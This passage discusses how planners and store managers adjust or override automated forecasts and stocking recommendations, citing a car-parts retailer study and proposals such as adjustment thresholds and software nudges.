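Some planners will exaggerate to offset a formula, as in the earlier examples. Others may stop looking for news because it no longer seems to affect the forecast. A senior vice president interviewed for *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* described the problem of being responsible for an automated forecast: "What does accountability without touchability create? Frustration." It is unclear how much planners would reduce their effort in practice.

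One remedy is to judge planners on the figures they enter, before the formula changes them. Inflating an adjustment from +40 to +80 would then hurt the planner's record. The firm should also keep the forecast separate from sales targets and stock decisions.

Pressure can come from other people too. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports on a study of a car-parts retailer with nearly half a million parts. An average store could stock only about 25,000 of them. A predictive model recommended which parts each store should carry, and a few managers could override its recommendations.

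In the product category studied, managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. They made the right decision in 53% of all cases, failed to override the model when they should have in about 10%, and overrode it when they probably shouldn't have in 38%. By these figures, only about one override in five was justified. If the model was right whenever managers wrongly overrode it, never overriding it would have been the right decision in about 80% of cases.

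The researchers nevertheless found that managers improved decisions about new products and those with volatile demand, for which the model had less useful information. But managers did not focus their overrides much on these products. The odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one.

Store owners' interests also affected the overrides. Independent owners were more worried about cash and suspected the model was a way to sell them more stock. Managers overrode the model about equally often for independent and company-owned stores, but 37% of their overrides for independent stores were downward, compared with 7% for company stores. As a result, independent stores often went without parts that would probably have sold. Better training in forecasting would not solve this. The researchers suggest changing the terms of sale, for example to consignment,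 so that the owner doesn't pay for a part until a customer buys it.

### Thresholds and nudges

Some researchers propose banning adjustments below a minimum size, because small ones often do no good. A firm can choose the threshold by grouping the past adjustments in its log by size and finding the size at which they start to help. But under a 10% minimum, a planner who wants to add 5% may add 10% instead. If many adjustments appear just above the threshold after the firm introduces it, planners are probably doing this.

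A nudge is gentler, because the planner can ignore it. In *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, Van Hove (2024) suggests using software to predict whether an adjustment is likely to help, based on its size and direction. If it is unlikely to help, the software prompts the planner to reconsider first whether to adjust at all, and then by how much. The planner later gets feedback by product type and reason for adjusting. Van Hove also recommends a measure used at the food company Kraft Heinz, the percentage of forecasts that planners leave unchanged. Tracking this encourages planners to make fewer adjustments, but a strict target could discourage them from reporting real news.

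Van Hove works for a software company, and the article is an opinion piece, not a trial. The over-optimistic supervisors in the experiments by Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee suggest that information alone may not be enough. A firm could test a nudge by showing it for a random half of the adjustments that would normally trigger it, then comparing the forecast value added in the two halves. The comparison should include adjustments that planners withdrew after seeing the nudge, because a nudge is mainly meant to prevent bad changes.
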